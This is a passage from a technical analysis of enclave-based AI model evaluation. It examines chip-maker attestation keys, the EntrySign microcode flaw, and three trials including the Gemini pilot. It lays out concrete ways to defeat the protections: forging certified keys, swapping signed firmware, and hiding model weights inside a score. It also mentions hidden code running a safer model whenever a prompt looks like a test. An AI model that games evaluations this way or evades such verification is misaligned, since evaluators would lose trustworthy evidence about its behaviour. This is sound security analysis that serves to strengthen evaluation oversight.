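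These powers are easy to overlook. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what seven parties to a confidential AI deployment, from the model provider to the end user, control and what the others must trust them for. The chip maker is not one of the seven. NVIDIA warns that the design does not protect against a compromised attestation administrator, side channels or physical attack, but does not mention a dishonest chip maker.

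### AMD's signing keys

A verifier checks a report from an AMD machine by following its signature back through a chain of certificates. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the chain starts with an AMD Root Key, which is different for each product line. The root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of an individual chip's key, the VCEK. The root and intermediate certificates are valid for 25 years and the chip's certificate for seven.

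A chip has many VCEKs, one for each combination of firmware versions. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) explains that the chip derives each key from its own secrets and the version numbers of its firmware. It can compute the keys for its current and older versions, but not for newer ones. A hash chain would have this property. If $k_{v-1} = H(k_v)$ for a one-way function $H$, anyone who has $k_v$ can compute the keys for all lower versions but none of the higher ones. Old firmware with a known vulnerability therefore can't sign as though it were the patched version.

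Trask and colleagues rely on this when they write that a platform "cannot misreport what it runs". The phrase is slightly too strong, because the hypervisor can make the firmware report an older version than the one it is running. AMD allows this so that customers have time to fetch new certificates. If the firmware works properly, the platform still can't report a newer version than the one it is running.

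AMD generates each certificate on request and doesn't store it. On the EPYC generations codenamed Milan and Genoa, a request contains the chip's identifier and four version numbers, three ranging from 0 to 127 and one from 0 to 255. Each chip therefore has $128^3 \times 256$, or about 537 million, possible keys. Customers can also fetch certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet. AMD can hardly have collected all these public keys from every chip before selling it. AMD doesn't explain what it keeps, but its servers must hold the chip's secret or an equivalent, and they could presumably compute the private keys as well. If so, a private key could exist outside the chip even if the chip never releases it.

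AMD certainly has access to its other kind of signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), because it generates the key itself. It has offered VLEKs to cloud operators since 2022 and holds a secret seed for each operator. When an operator requests a key for one of its machines, AMD computes it from the seed and the firmware versions, encrypts it so that only that machine's chip can decrypt it, and sends it to the operator to load. The operator can then prevent its customers' virtual machines from using the VCEK.

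AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that a VLEK certificate contains the operator's identifier instead of the chip's. All of an operator's chips of one product line and firmware version share the same VLEK, so anyone who extracted it from one machine could sign for all of them. A verifier also can't tell from the certificate alone whether a chip is on a register of known chips.

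AMD publishes lists of revoked certificates in the standard internet format, which identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number. Because AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero, such a list cannot revoke one chip's certificate and leave the others valid. AMD could stop issuing certificates for a stolen key, but the thief could still present a certificate issued earlier until it expired, unless the verifier kept its own list of compromised chips.

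### Intel's certificates and stored keys

Intel built its certificate chain for SGX and uses it for TDX too. Intel's root authority certifies two intermediate authorities, one of which issues the certificate for a machine's Provisioning Certification Key. That key certifies a second key, held by an Intel program called the quoting enclave. The enclave puts a virtual machine's measurements in a report that outsiders can check, and signs it with this second key.

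Besides the certificates, the verifier needs the information Intel publishes on the identity of its own enclaves and the security status of each processor type at each firmware version. It also needs certificate revocation lists. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* provides for separate lists from the root and both intermediate authorities.

Intel is fairly open about holding copies of some keys. A server with more than one processor establishes a set of root keys for the whole machine and sends them to Intel, which derives the public keys for its certificates from them. If the operator registers the machine directly, Intel stores the root keys. The operator can instead send them with its certificate request, in which case Intel derives what it needs and discards them. The certificate's `CachedKeys` field records whether Intel stored the keys. An evaluator could insist on a machine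 whose keys Intel hasn't stored, but it would have to trust Intel to have discarded them.

### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

NVIDIA gives each confidential GPU a private key during manufacture and certifies the matching public key through a chain that leads back to its own root certificate. The GPU can then sign a report about its firmware, much as a processor does. An evaluation that uses a GPU therefore produces two reports, usually from chips made by different companies, and the evaluator has to know that both concern the same computation.

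Software inside the virtual machine links the processor's report to the GPU. As the virtual machine starts, the measurements in the processor's report come to cover the GPU driver and a program that checks the GPU. That program requests a report from the GPU, compares it with NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. The evaluator sees from the processor's report that the expected program is running, and infers that it would have stopped if the GPU had failed the check. In the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues included NVIDIA's attestation software in the attested software stack for this purpose.

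The arrangement adds a second chip maker that the evaluator must trust. If the processor's maker helped the operator forge a processor report, the operator could attach a genuine GPU, with a genuine report, to a sham enclave. If NVIDIA helped instead, the operator could connect a genuine enclave to a fake GPU with a real certificate. The program in the enclave would accept the fake GPU and send it the weights and prompts.

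Trask and colleagues assume a single hardware manufacturer in their claim about collusion, but their pilot used hardware from two, Intel and NVIDIA, and help from either would have been enough for collusion to succeed.

### Certifying a key that no chip holds

The easiest way for a chip maker and an operator to defeat an enclave is to leave the enclave out. A verifier accepts a report $r$ with signature $\sigma$, made by the holder of public key $pk$, if

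$$\text{Verify}(pk, r, \sigma) \wedge \text{Cert}(pk) \wedge (n = n^*) \wedge (m = m^*) \wedge (v \geq v_{\min}).$$

Here $n$, $m$ and $v$ are the nonce, the measurements and the firmware versions in the report. The verifier sent $n^*$, expects $m^*$ and requires at least version $v_{\min}$. Whoever has the private key can write a report in which all three have values the verifier will accept. The only check they can't pass on their own is $\text{Cert}(pk)$, the chip maker's certification that a genuine chip holds the key.

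The fraud would go as follows.

1. The operator generates a key pair on an ordinary server, and the chip maker issues a certificate for the public half as if it belonged to a new chip.
2. The evaluator asks for an enclave running the agreed software, and sends a nonce.
3. A program on the server writes a report containing the nonce, the agreed measurements, the latest firmware versions and an encryption key of the operator's own. It signs the report with the certified key.
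4. The evaluator finds a valid certificate chain, a fresh nonce and matching measurements, and sends its prompts encrypted with the operator's key. The developer does the same with its weights.

The operator can now read both secrets and report any test result it likes. AMD could make this possible without issuing a false certificate, by sending the operator's VLEK without the encryption that ties the key to a chip. The certificate would be the same one that the operator's other customers check.

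An outsider would have trouble noticing an extra certificate. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* states that AMD's interface has no method for listing its contents, and that a caller must know a chip's identifier to request its certificate. Nobody outside AMD can therefore count the certificates and compare the total with the number of chips sold. AMD keeps its signing keys in hardware security modules, devices built to prevent the keys from being copied. This protects the keys from theft but doesn't stop AMD from using them to sign something false.

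The assumption that the chip maker and the cloud operator do not collude fits only one scenario well, in which the chip maker certifies a fraudulent key and the operator diverts the evaluator's connection to a machine that uses it. The operator can't issue certificates, and the chip maker doesn't control the connection, so acting alone it would have to find another way to divert the traffic. Together they need no laboratory, chip flaw or physical access, and they leave no modified machine for an investigator to find.

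### What a report identifies by hash and what by number

A chip maker could also change the firmware on a genuine chip. Whether an evaluator would notice depends on how the attestation report identifies each firmware layer.

| Layer | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|
| AMD microcode | A patch level |
| AMD security processor: bootloader, operating system and SEV-SNP firmware | A security version number for each |
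| Intel microcode and related processor firmware | Security version numbers |
| Intel's TDX module, the program that keeps virtual machines isolated | A hash and a security version number |
| NVIDIA GPU firmware | Measurements, which the verifier compares with NVIDIA's reference values |
| The virtual machine's own software | Hashes |

Unlike a hash, a security version number changes only if the chip maker decides to change it, so two different programs can carry the same number. The number is meant to distinguish repaired firmware from unrepaired firmware, and AMD allots one byte to each component, enough for 256 values. AMD's reports also contain a version and build number for the SEV-SNP firmware, but AMD assigns those too.

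Intel's approach is better for the TDX module, because an evaluator who knows the hash of the public release can reject any other module. But Intel also signs the code that measures the module, so a dishonest Intel could sign a version of that code that always reports the expected hash.

### Whether the closed layer can be aimed at one victim

Trask and colleagues argue that the closed firmware and microcode pose only a limited danger, because this layer is identical for every user and "offers an operator no way to target a specific victim". If that were so, an operator who wanted to read one evaluator's prompts would need a back door in everybody's machines, where any of thousands of customers and researchers might find it.

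The argument is mostly right about an operator acting alone, which can't sign firmware and has to choose from the chip maker's releases. But the layer isn't really identical for everyone, because the operator decides which release each machine runs and when to update it. It could put one customer on a machine with old, vulnerable firmware and everyone else on the latest version. Requiring a minimum version prevents this. The operator can also tell an AMD chip to leave its reports unsigned, but the evaluator would then refuse to send anything.

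The argument fails if the chip maker colludes with the cloud operator. AMD could sign a different firmware image with the same version numbers as the public one and give it to one operator for one machine. The chip derives its signing key from the version numbers, not from the firmware's contents, so its reports would still carry a valid signature.

The change to the firmware could be very small. AMD's firmware includes a command that decrypts an enclave's memory for debugging, and it rejects the command if the customer has forbidden debugging. The special image would only have to skip that check. The hypervisor can replace the firmware while enclaves are running and later roll back to the previous version, so the operator could install the special image after the evaluator's inspection, read the evaluator's prompts, and then remove the image.

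The chip maker can give different users different versions of the closed layer, and AMD's reports give users no way to check whether it has. Chip makers could improve on this without publishing any source code, by including in each report a hash of the firmware, taken by code that the operator can't replace. Users could then compare hashes and see whether one of them had received something different. The chip maker could still hide a back door, but only by putting it in every user's firmware.

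### EntrySign

In 2024 researchers at Google found that an operator could do some of this without AMD's cooperation. AMD signs microcode so that nobody else can change how its processors carry out instructions. The flaw the researchers found, EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), let anyone with administrator access to a machine load their own microcode.

Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, reproduces Google's explanation. To check a patch, the processor computes a hash of AMD's public key and of the patch's contents. Instead of a proper hash function, AMD used CMAC, a message authentication code. This is a checksum that depends on a secret key, and nobody designed it to withstand a forger who knows the key. CMAC works through a message in blocks and feeds each result into the next step:

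$$c_i = E_K(c_{i-1} \oplus m_i),$$

where $m_i$ is a block of the message, $E_K$ is encryption with the key $K$, and $\oplus$ compares two blocks bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. Suppose that a forger replaces the earlier blocks, so that the running value is $c'_{i-1}$ instead of $c_{i-1}$. A forger who knows $K$ can compute both values and choose the next block to be

$$m'_i = m_i \oplus c_{i-1} \oplus c'_{i-1}.$$

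The difference then cancels, because $c'_{i-1} \oplus m'_i = c_{i-1} \oplus m_i$. The running value returns to $c_i$, and the forged patch has the same checksum as the genuine one.

Every Zen processor needed the same key to perform the check, so a leak from any one would have compromised the rest. The researchers noticed that the key from an old Zen 1 processor was the example key printed in the NIST publication that describes CMAC. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. With this key, they could make public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's, and microcode patches that had the same signature as something AMD had signed.

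The researchers tested their demonstration on an EPYC server processor and a Ryzen processor (Openwall, 2025). Their patch made the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4. It also marked the number as invalid, so that carefully written software would ignore it. An attacker could leave out that marking, and an enclave that took its encryption keys from this instruction might then use keys the attacker could guess. AMD said that customers' virtual machines under SEV-SNP could lose both confidentiality and integrity.

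AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. It also changed the security processor's firmware so that the new check is in place before the main processor cores can try to load a microcode patch. Otherwise, malicious microcode could already be running when the fix arrived.

Customers also needed a way to tell whether an operator had installed the repair. AMD raised the security version number of its SEV-SNP firmware to 24 on EPYC 7003 processors and 23 on the 9004 series. A verifier can reject any lower number, and the unrepaired firmware can't compute the signing key for the higher one. A number from the microcode would have been much weaker evidence, because someone who forged a patch could presumably choose its patch level too. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a notice about a later flaw, has a column for the version values that appear in attestation.

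Bachmeyer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, raised a good objection to the advice that a virtual machine should confirm the repair from its own report. If an attacker controls both the hypervisor and the microcode of an unrepaired processor, the virtual machine can't trust the instructions it uses to make the check, so it learns very little from the result. Someone else therefore has to make the check. A remote evaluator checks the report's signature on its own computer, and the report comes from the security processor, whose firmware is separate from the microcode of the main cores.

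The fix took months to reach customers. Google told AMD about the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix under embargo on 17 December, and the two companies announced it on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the first report. ASUS had inadvertently revealed the patch's existence two weeks earlier in the notes for a motherboard update. AMD didn't add its Zen 5 processors to the list of affected products until April. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), a complete fix requires new motherboard firmware from the server's manufacturer, because updating the operating system isn't enough.

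During those 131 days, Google, itself a cloud operator, knew how to load its own microcode on AMD machines. There is no sign that it misused this knowledge, and its researchers helped customers by reporting the flaw. But, as with Fabricked, an operator that found the flaw first could have kept it secret and loaded malicious microcode on only one victim's machine. AMD's earlier mistake would have made this possible without AMD's cooperation.

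Intel has had a similar problem. According to Unmitigated Risk, a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake chips in March 2026 by running his own microcode. The key is in the hardware, so Intel can't fix this with a patch.

### What outsiders can inspect

Independent auditors might catch such mistakes earlier if they could read the code, but they generally can't read microcode. *CustomProcessingUnit* (2023), a paper on reverse-engineering Intel's microcode, points out that manufacturers keep the details confidential and encrypt their patches as well as signing them, which prevents independent audits.

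The chip makers have published the source code for some of their firmware and drivers. Trask and colleagues describe the security processor's firmware as closed source, but AMD released source code for its SEV firmware in 2023. Intel publishes the source code for its TDX module. NVIDIA has open-sourced the Linux kernel driver that runs inside the virtual machine, but ships the GPU's firmware as signed binaries.

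Published source code shows what the chip maker says it shipped. To confirm that a particular machine is running it, an outsider must build the source, get the same bits as the official binary apart from the signature, and find the hash of those bits in the machine's report. Few chip makers help with the last step. Unmitigated Risk reports that a standard format for reference values was maturing by the end of 2025, but very few vendors were publishing their measurements.

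The attestation report contains the hash of Intel's TDX module, so in principle someone could check whether the module running on an operator's machine matches one built from Intel's source. For AMD's firmware, the report contains only version numbers. Even if someone rebuilt AMD's source and got a perfect match with the file that AMD distributes, they couldn't tell from the report whether the machine was running that file or another one that AMD had signed with the same version numbers.

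## Who signed and who checked in three enclave evaluations

The chip maker's code sits well below the program that runs an evaluation. Between the two are the firmware that starts the virtual machine, its operating system, and often an online service that checks the attestation report for the user. On a rented machine, the cloud operator may supply and sign all three, so an evaluator can depend on the operator's signature as much as on the chip maker's.

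### From the chip to the operating system

An ordinary computer starts by running firmware stored on its motherboard. A virtual machine has no motherboard, so the cloud operator provides a program called virtual firmware, which runs first and loads the operating system. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security firm CENSUS, examines this arrangement on Google Cloud. CENSUS had early access to machines with Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100, the combination the Gemini pilot later used.

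On these machines the hash of the virtual firmware goes into a register called MRTD. The measurements of later layers go into four other registers, which software can add to but not overwrite. Adding a measurement $m$ to a register that holds $r$ gives

$$r' = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two strings of bits. Anyone who knows all the measurements and their order can work out the final value in advance. CENSUS tried this with a standard Ubuntu system. One of the four registers matched exactly, and those that its set-up didn't use stayed at zero. CENSUS didn't precompute the register that records the earliest part of the start-up, because its contents vary too much.

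The virtual firmware helps supply the measurements, which is a weakness because malicious firmware could start an altered operating system and record the hash of the approved one. The four registers would then hold the values the evaluator expects, and only MRTD would differ. An evaluator therefore has to know what the firmware behind a given MRTD value does.

CENSUS found that Google signs its virtual firmware and offers a tool for checking MRTD, but doesn't publish the source code. A user can confirm that the firmware came from Google, but has to reverse-engineer it or take Google's word for what it does. Google could sign a second version that misreports the operating system, and a user who checked only for Google's signature would accept it.

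Google also supplies the operating system in Confidential Space, the ready-made enclave environment that the Gemini pilot used. The operating system starts the other programs, manages their memory and controls their network connections, so whoever signs it could add code that copies the prompts once the enclave has decrypted them. Trask and colleagues report that its source code is open, that Google publishes reference values for it, and that outsiders have validated the build process. These measures make a back door harder to hide. But the build inputs include Google's private signing keys, so outsiders can't rebuild an individual release to confirm that its image came from the published source.

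CENSUS found that NVIDIA's GPU attestation report covers the GPU's firmware and hardware settings but not the driver, which runs in the virtual machine and sets up the GPU and its encrypted connection. A malicious driver could tamper with that connection while the GPU kept producing genuine reports. Evidence about the driver has to come from the processor's measurements, which in turn depend on the operating system and the virtual firmware.

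CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave, which signs reports for outsiders, and got the same hash as Intel's official version. It found no documentation or tools that would let outsiders do the same for Intel's TDX module, and concluded that users had to treat that module's hash as a black box. These findings date from April 2025, when Google was still offering the machines as a private preview, and Intel or Google may have improved matters since.

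### The service that checks the report

Checking a TDX report by hand is laborious because the user has to gather Intel's certificates and lists and compare every register with its reference value. CENSUS did this, and also tried Intel's Trust Authority, an online service that automates most of this work. The user sends the report to the service, which returns a token, a signed statement of the measurements and of whether the machine's firmware is up to date. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA also run attestation services.

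A user who relies on the token checks much less. Accepting a report directly requires, among other things, $\text{Cert}(pk)$, the chip maker's certification that a genuine chip holds the signing key. Accepting a token requires only

$$\text{Verify}(pk_S, t, \tau) \wedge (n = n^*) \wedge (m = m^*).$$

Here $t$ is the token, $\tau$ is its signature, and $pk_S$ is the service's public key. The nonce $n$ and the measurements $m$ are whatever the service wrote in the token. The user's check no longer includes $\text{Cert}(pk)$, the one condition that an operator can't meet without the chip maker. The service should have checked it, but the user has only the service's signature as evidence. Anyone with the service's private key can sign a token that describes a valid enclave when the machine is an ordinary server.

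CENSUS likewise warns that unless the user compares the token with the original report, the root of trust moves from the hardware to the service. This can cause trouble even when everyone is honest. CENSUS found a bug during its tests, reported it to Intel, and presents it as an example of how operational faults can undermine attestation.

If the chip maker runs the service, the user has no additional company to trust. CENSUS notes that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that vouches for a machine's attestation key. Intel could therefore already re-sign a doctored report without breaking the chain of certificates, though CENSUS thinks this unlikely. But if the cloud operator runs the service, it can vouch for its own machines and pass off a fake enclave without anyone's help.

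### Three evaluations and the companies behind them

Three published trials show who held these roles in practice. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first, a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The second is the Attestable Audits prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built at Cambridge in 2025, and the third is the Gemini pilot of 2026. In the table, the system builder is whoever wrote the software that ran the evaluation inside the enclave.

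| Role | 2024 trial | Attestable Audits (2025) | Gemini pilot (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic, using GPT-2 as a stand-in | The researchers, using the open-weight Llama-3.1-8B | Google |
| Evaluator | UK AI Safety Institute | The researchers, using public benchmarks | AVERI, with prompts from MLCommons; Singapore AISI, with its own prompts |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
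| Chip maker | AMD and NVIDIA | AWS | Intel and NVIDIA |
| System builder | OpenMined | The researchers | OpenMined and Google |
| Verifier | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Anyone with AWS's public key | Google, with NVIDIA's software for the GPU |

In all three columns the cloud operator holds at least one other role that bears on attestation.

### The 2024 trial: Microsoft as operator and verifier

The 2024 trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Anthropic and the UK institute each ran a server holding its own asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote evaluation code against the mock versions and submitted it with rules on how the enclave could use the real assets. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then fetched the real model and data over encrypted connections, ran the code, sent the result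 to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4 per cent of that time, and the human steps took the rest. The workload was only GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. Trask and colleagues wrote that users didn't have to trust the cloud provider, because an attestation service guaranteed the enclave's integrity. They added that anyone could run such a service, and that users would have to trust whoever did. One of the two services they used belonged to Microsoft, so participants who no longer had to trust Microsoft as the cloud provider still had to trust it to check the enclave.

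Microsoft could have exploited this by starting the evaluation software on an unprotected virtual machine and having its attestation service sign a token certifying it as a genuine enclave. This would not have required AMD's signature, which was the reason for using an enclave. NVIDIA's check would still have passed, because Microsoft could have attached a real H100, which would have produced a real report. Anthropic and the institute would then have sent their secrets to a machine that Microsoft could read.

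OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the model and the data were both public. Nobody therefore had a reason to try to extract either from the enclave.

People on the 2024 call asked for something like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection, instead of the technical detail. Trask and colleagues still name this as the long-run goal in their 2026 report. A padlock would save time, but an evaluator who sees only that can't tell whether the chip maker, an independent party or the operator itself did the checking.

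### Attestable Audits: AWS as operator and chip maker

In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, anyone can check an attestation against known measurements and the hardware vendor's public key, so the protocol doesn't need a verification service. The software publishes each attestation in a transparency log, where the public can look it up later.

The protocol has three stages. In the optional first stage, an enclave receives the developer's model $M$ and makes a smaller version, $M_q$, by storing the weights at lower precision. It then publishes an attestation $A_{M \to M_q}$ that links the hashes of the two models. In the second stage, an enclave loads $M_q$, the audit code $AC$ and the audit dataset $AD$, runs the test, and publishes $A_{M_q,\,AC+AD \to R}$, which ties the result $R$ to those inputs. In the third stage, a user sends a prompt to the model in an enclave. The enclave runs the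 model only if its hash matches the earlier attestations, and returns the answer with a signed statement that the model scored $R$.

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for the test and sell a different one. Of the three trials, only Attestable Audits protects against this fraud, because the hashes of the two models would not match and the user's enclave would stop.

The evaluation still depends on AWS, which designs the Nitro hardware, operates the machines and holds the key that signs the attestations. AWS could run an unprotected copy of the software, sign an attestation for it, and read whatever the two sides sent. It could falsify a result even more easily by skipping the test and signing $A_{M_q,\,AC+AD \to R'}$ with any score $R'$. The log would record the false attestation like any other. An independent check of the attestation wouldn't help, because it could confirm only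 that AWS had signed it.

Schnabl and colleagues say they defend against memory snapshots and other attacks by privileged insiders, but with Nitro that defence does not hold against the hardware vendor. They chose Nitro as a conservative lowest common denominator and expect the protocol to work on TDX and SEV-SNP too, where the chip maker and the cloud operator are normally different companies.

Nitro was also slow, because the prototype had no GPU. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and the handling of toxic requests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) per second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. The researchers reported that 100,000 tokens cost \$5.80 in the enclave, \$2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and \$0.12 on the GPU, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the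 GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the processor without the enclave to the GPU.

The slow hardware also affected what the result meant. To fit the model into memory, the researchers reduced its precision to four bits per parameter, and it scored 51.4 per cent on the general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9 per cent for the GPU version. An attestation can prove that the reduced-precision model $M_q$ came from the original $M$, but not that the two behave alike, so a user who talks to $M$ may be relying on a score that only $M_q$ received.

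### The Gemini pilot

The Gemini pilot was the first of the three with real secrets on both sides. Google supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying AI systems, brought prompts from AILuminate, the safety benchmark of the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and they covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore.

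Trask and colleagues used one virtual machine with one H100. Google streamed the weights into the virtual machine, and Google's own server software ran the model. AVERI encrypted the prompts, and only AVERI decrypted the answers, which its staff then judged.

In explaining the method, Trask and colleagues describe an enclave in which every layer above the chip's firmware comes from public source code that anyone can rebuild. Each participant checks the attestation itself, and nobody has to rely on a central service. The pilot fell short of this description in three ways, all of which they disclose near the end of their report:

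- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, which, as they put it, "increases the trust placed in" Google.
- Outsiders could not independently rebuild the guest operating system.
- Gemini needed some proprietary code to run, and the evaluators could neither inspect all of it nor confine it to an approved list of operations.

### How an allow-list handles hidden code

The approved list was meant to solve a problem left unsolved in the 2024 trial, where the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, but the owner of a commercial model would not accept it.

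With a list of permitted functions in force, Google would write its inference code entirely with an open-source library such as PyTorch or JAX, and black out the lines that reveal how Gemini works. A program called syft-restrict, running in the enclave, would check that the blacked-out lines call only listed functions, so that they could not, for example, start a network server. The evaluator would receive the redacted code and an attestation of this check, then decide whether to approve the code. The evaluator could hide parts of its own code in the same way.

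A restriction of this kind should stop hidden code from opening a connection and sending the prompts to Google. It is less good at controlling what leaves the enclave by permitted routes. Suppose that an evaluator's hidden code computes a score $s$ between 0 and 100 and returns

$$10^6 s + w,$$

where $w$ is a six-digit piece of the model's weights. The code uses only multiplication and addition, which any list would have to allow, and the evaluator can easily separate the two numbers afterwards. Trask and colleagues do require that the functions open to an evaluator should not leak intellectual property, but whether a multiplication leaks anything depends on what the program multiplies.

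Limiting the output works better here. Schnabl and colleagues run untrusted code in a sandbox, an isolated area within the enclave, and let it return only a single aggregate result. If that result is the number of correct answers out of 500, it has 501 possible values and can carry at most $\log_2 501 \approx 9$ bits. Four-bit weights for a model with eight billion parameters take up about 32 billion bits, so a thief would need billions of runs. However, AVERI wanted to read Gemini's answers, not just count them, and full answers can carry far more information.

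Hidden inference code could get around the allow-list in a similar way, by doing a few extra seconds of permitted arithmetic whenever a prompt mentioned a certain subject. The cloud operator, which in this pilot was also the company that wrote the code, could measure the delay from outside the enclave. Hidden code made entirely of permitted arithmetic could also run a safer model whenever a prompt looked like a test, so an allow-list doesn't guarantee honest answers either.

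The pilot had a more basic problem than these, because the software that handled the evaluators' prompts in plain text included Google's proprietary code. Trask and colleagues report that removing this code, by running Gemini on open-source components alone, was too large an engineering job for the project.

### The smallest sufficient groups

The next table lists the fewest parties who could have defeated each protection. The entries are inferences from the published set-ups, and there is no sign that anyone did any of these things. The entries assume that each company misuses only the keys, software and machines its role gives it, and that the participants accepted the verdict of the verifier named in the earlier table. They exclude chip flaws and physical attacks, although either could let an operator succeed alone in any of the three trials. A "false result" is one that deceives the evaluator.

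| Aim | 2024 trial | Attestable Audits (2025) | Gemini pilot (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
| Stealing the weights | Microsoft | AWS | OpenMined, probably with an evaluator's help |
| Faking the result | Microsoft or Anthropic | AWS | Google |

Anthropic appears in the bottom row because it could have supplied a different model from the one it claimed to be testing. Both sides approved the code, but the institute could not see the weights. Google could have done the same in the Gemini pilot. Trask and colleagues describe no step that compares the weights in the enclave with those Google's customers use, so Google could have faked the result without interfering with the enclave.

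The weights in the Gemini pilot are the one case in which it is not clear that any single company could have broken confidentiality alone. Google already had the weights, so the risk was that another company would take them. Intel could have certified a false enclave, but Google decided which machine received the weights and used its own. OpenMined was better placed, because its program PySyft managed the confidential material inside the enclave. A back door in PySyft could have disguised pieces of the weights as encrypted answers, which Google could not read, and sent them to an evaluator. But PySyft's source code is public, Google's security staff examined the system, and Google might well have noticed answers that ran to gigabytes.

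OpenMined might also have been able to read the prompts in both of its trials if there had been a back door that nobody spotted. It has ties to Google, too. The Gemini report's lead author lists both organisations as affiliations, and OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders. These ties do not suggest misconduct, but they make OpenMined a weaker check on Google than an unconnected company would be.

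### Whether Google alone could have read the prompts

Based on what Trask and colleagues disclose, Google could have read the evaluators' prompts in several ways without help from Intel or NVIDIA.

Google's simplest way to deceive the evaluators was to have its verification service certify an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave. Google could also have started a genuine enclave with an altered operating system and published the altered system's measurement as a reference value. It would have had to bypass the build process that outsiders had validated, but the evaluators could not have exposed the change by rebuilding the system themselves. CENSUS found in 2025 that Google withheld the source code of its virtual firmware. If Google was still withholding it, it could have hidden a change there as well.

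Google could also have put the back door in Gemini's proprietary code. This would not have required a false measurement, because the evaluators had agreed to run the code without seeing all of it. The code would have needed a way to get the prompts out. The server software communicated with the rest of the system over Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it had no obvious need for the network. But blocking any other connection would have depended partly on the operating system, which was also Google's.

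Fixing one of these weaknesses would not have fixed the others. If AVERI had checked Intel's signature itself, it would have known that the enclave was genuine, but not what Google's operating system and inference code did inside it. In the 2024 trial, if the participants had checked the chip makers' signatures themselves and could also inspect all the software that Microsoft supplied, Microsoft would have needed help from AMD or NVIDIA to get around the enclave's protections, as the claim about collusion supposes.

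### Why the partners went ahead

Trask and colleagues give practical reasons for the compromises. They say replacing the proprietary code would have taken too much work, and they justify relying on the operating system by citing its open source code, published reference values and outside validation. They don't explain why they used Google's verification service, but they say future work will revisit these security questions.

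According to the report, AVERI was told about the proprietary code and "accepted the overall setup with the enclave". The report doesn't give AVERI's reasons or mention a similar conversation with the Singapore institute. Four AVERI staff co-wrote the report, so AVERI has at least put its name to a document that discloses all three limits.

A likely reason is that the realistic alternative was Google's API, where the prompts could have accidentally passed from a log into a training set. Trask and colleagues stress that their method prevents even accidental leaks of this kind, and the pilot probably did so despite its limits. Prompts in an enclave don't reach a log unless somebody builds a way for them to get there. Google would have had to sign a false statement or plant a back door to read them, in a project that involved four outside organisations.

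In Google's public announcement, Isaac and colleagues go further, writing that the partners can "cryptographically verify" that each side's material stays private, and that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They mention neither Google's part in the verification nor the code that the evaluators could not inspect. The technical report supports the narrower claim that Google could not have seen the prompts by accident.

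## What reproducible builds can and cannot remove

A company that signs software for an enclave can also sign a malicious version, and a user who checks only the signature will accept it. A 2024 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, applied this to every vendor whose software is included in a confidential virtual machine. Each of them can publish the reference value of a malicious program, and users can check who published the value but not what the program does.

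Reproducible builds are the usual remedy. A compiler and other tools turn the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the enclave loads and measures. If anyone can repeat the build and get the same binary, bit for bit, anyone can work out the reference value without relying on the company that signed the software.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

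Most software doesn't build reproducibly by default. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists the usual causes. Compilers write the build time into the binary. A build that runs several jobs at once may save the results in whatever order the jobs finish. Linkers, which join compiled pieces into one program, record full file paths, so Alice's build in `/home/alice` differs from Bob's in `/home/bob`. Archive tools don't always pack files in the same order. A newer compiler may translate the same source into different instructions.

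These differences are usually harmless, but the measurement can't show that, because one changed timestamp alters the hash as completely as a back door would. Developers therefore have to eliminate every such difference before a mismatch can suggest tampering.

The fixes are mostly simple, if tedious. Build tools can take the date from a setting called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which everyone sets to the date of the last change to the source. Scripts can sort files before packing them, and compiler options can replace the real file path with a fixed one. Everyone also has to use the same versions of the compiler and libraries, preferably identified by hash. Nix, a package manager and build system, does this last part well. But Arko and Asad point out that Nix makes the build environment reproducible, which doesn't guarantee the same output. A compiler that writes the current time into every binary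 will still do so under Nix.

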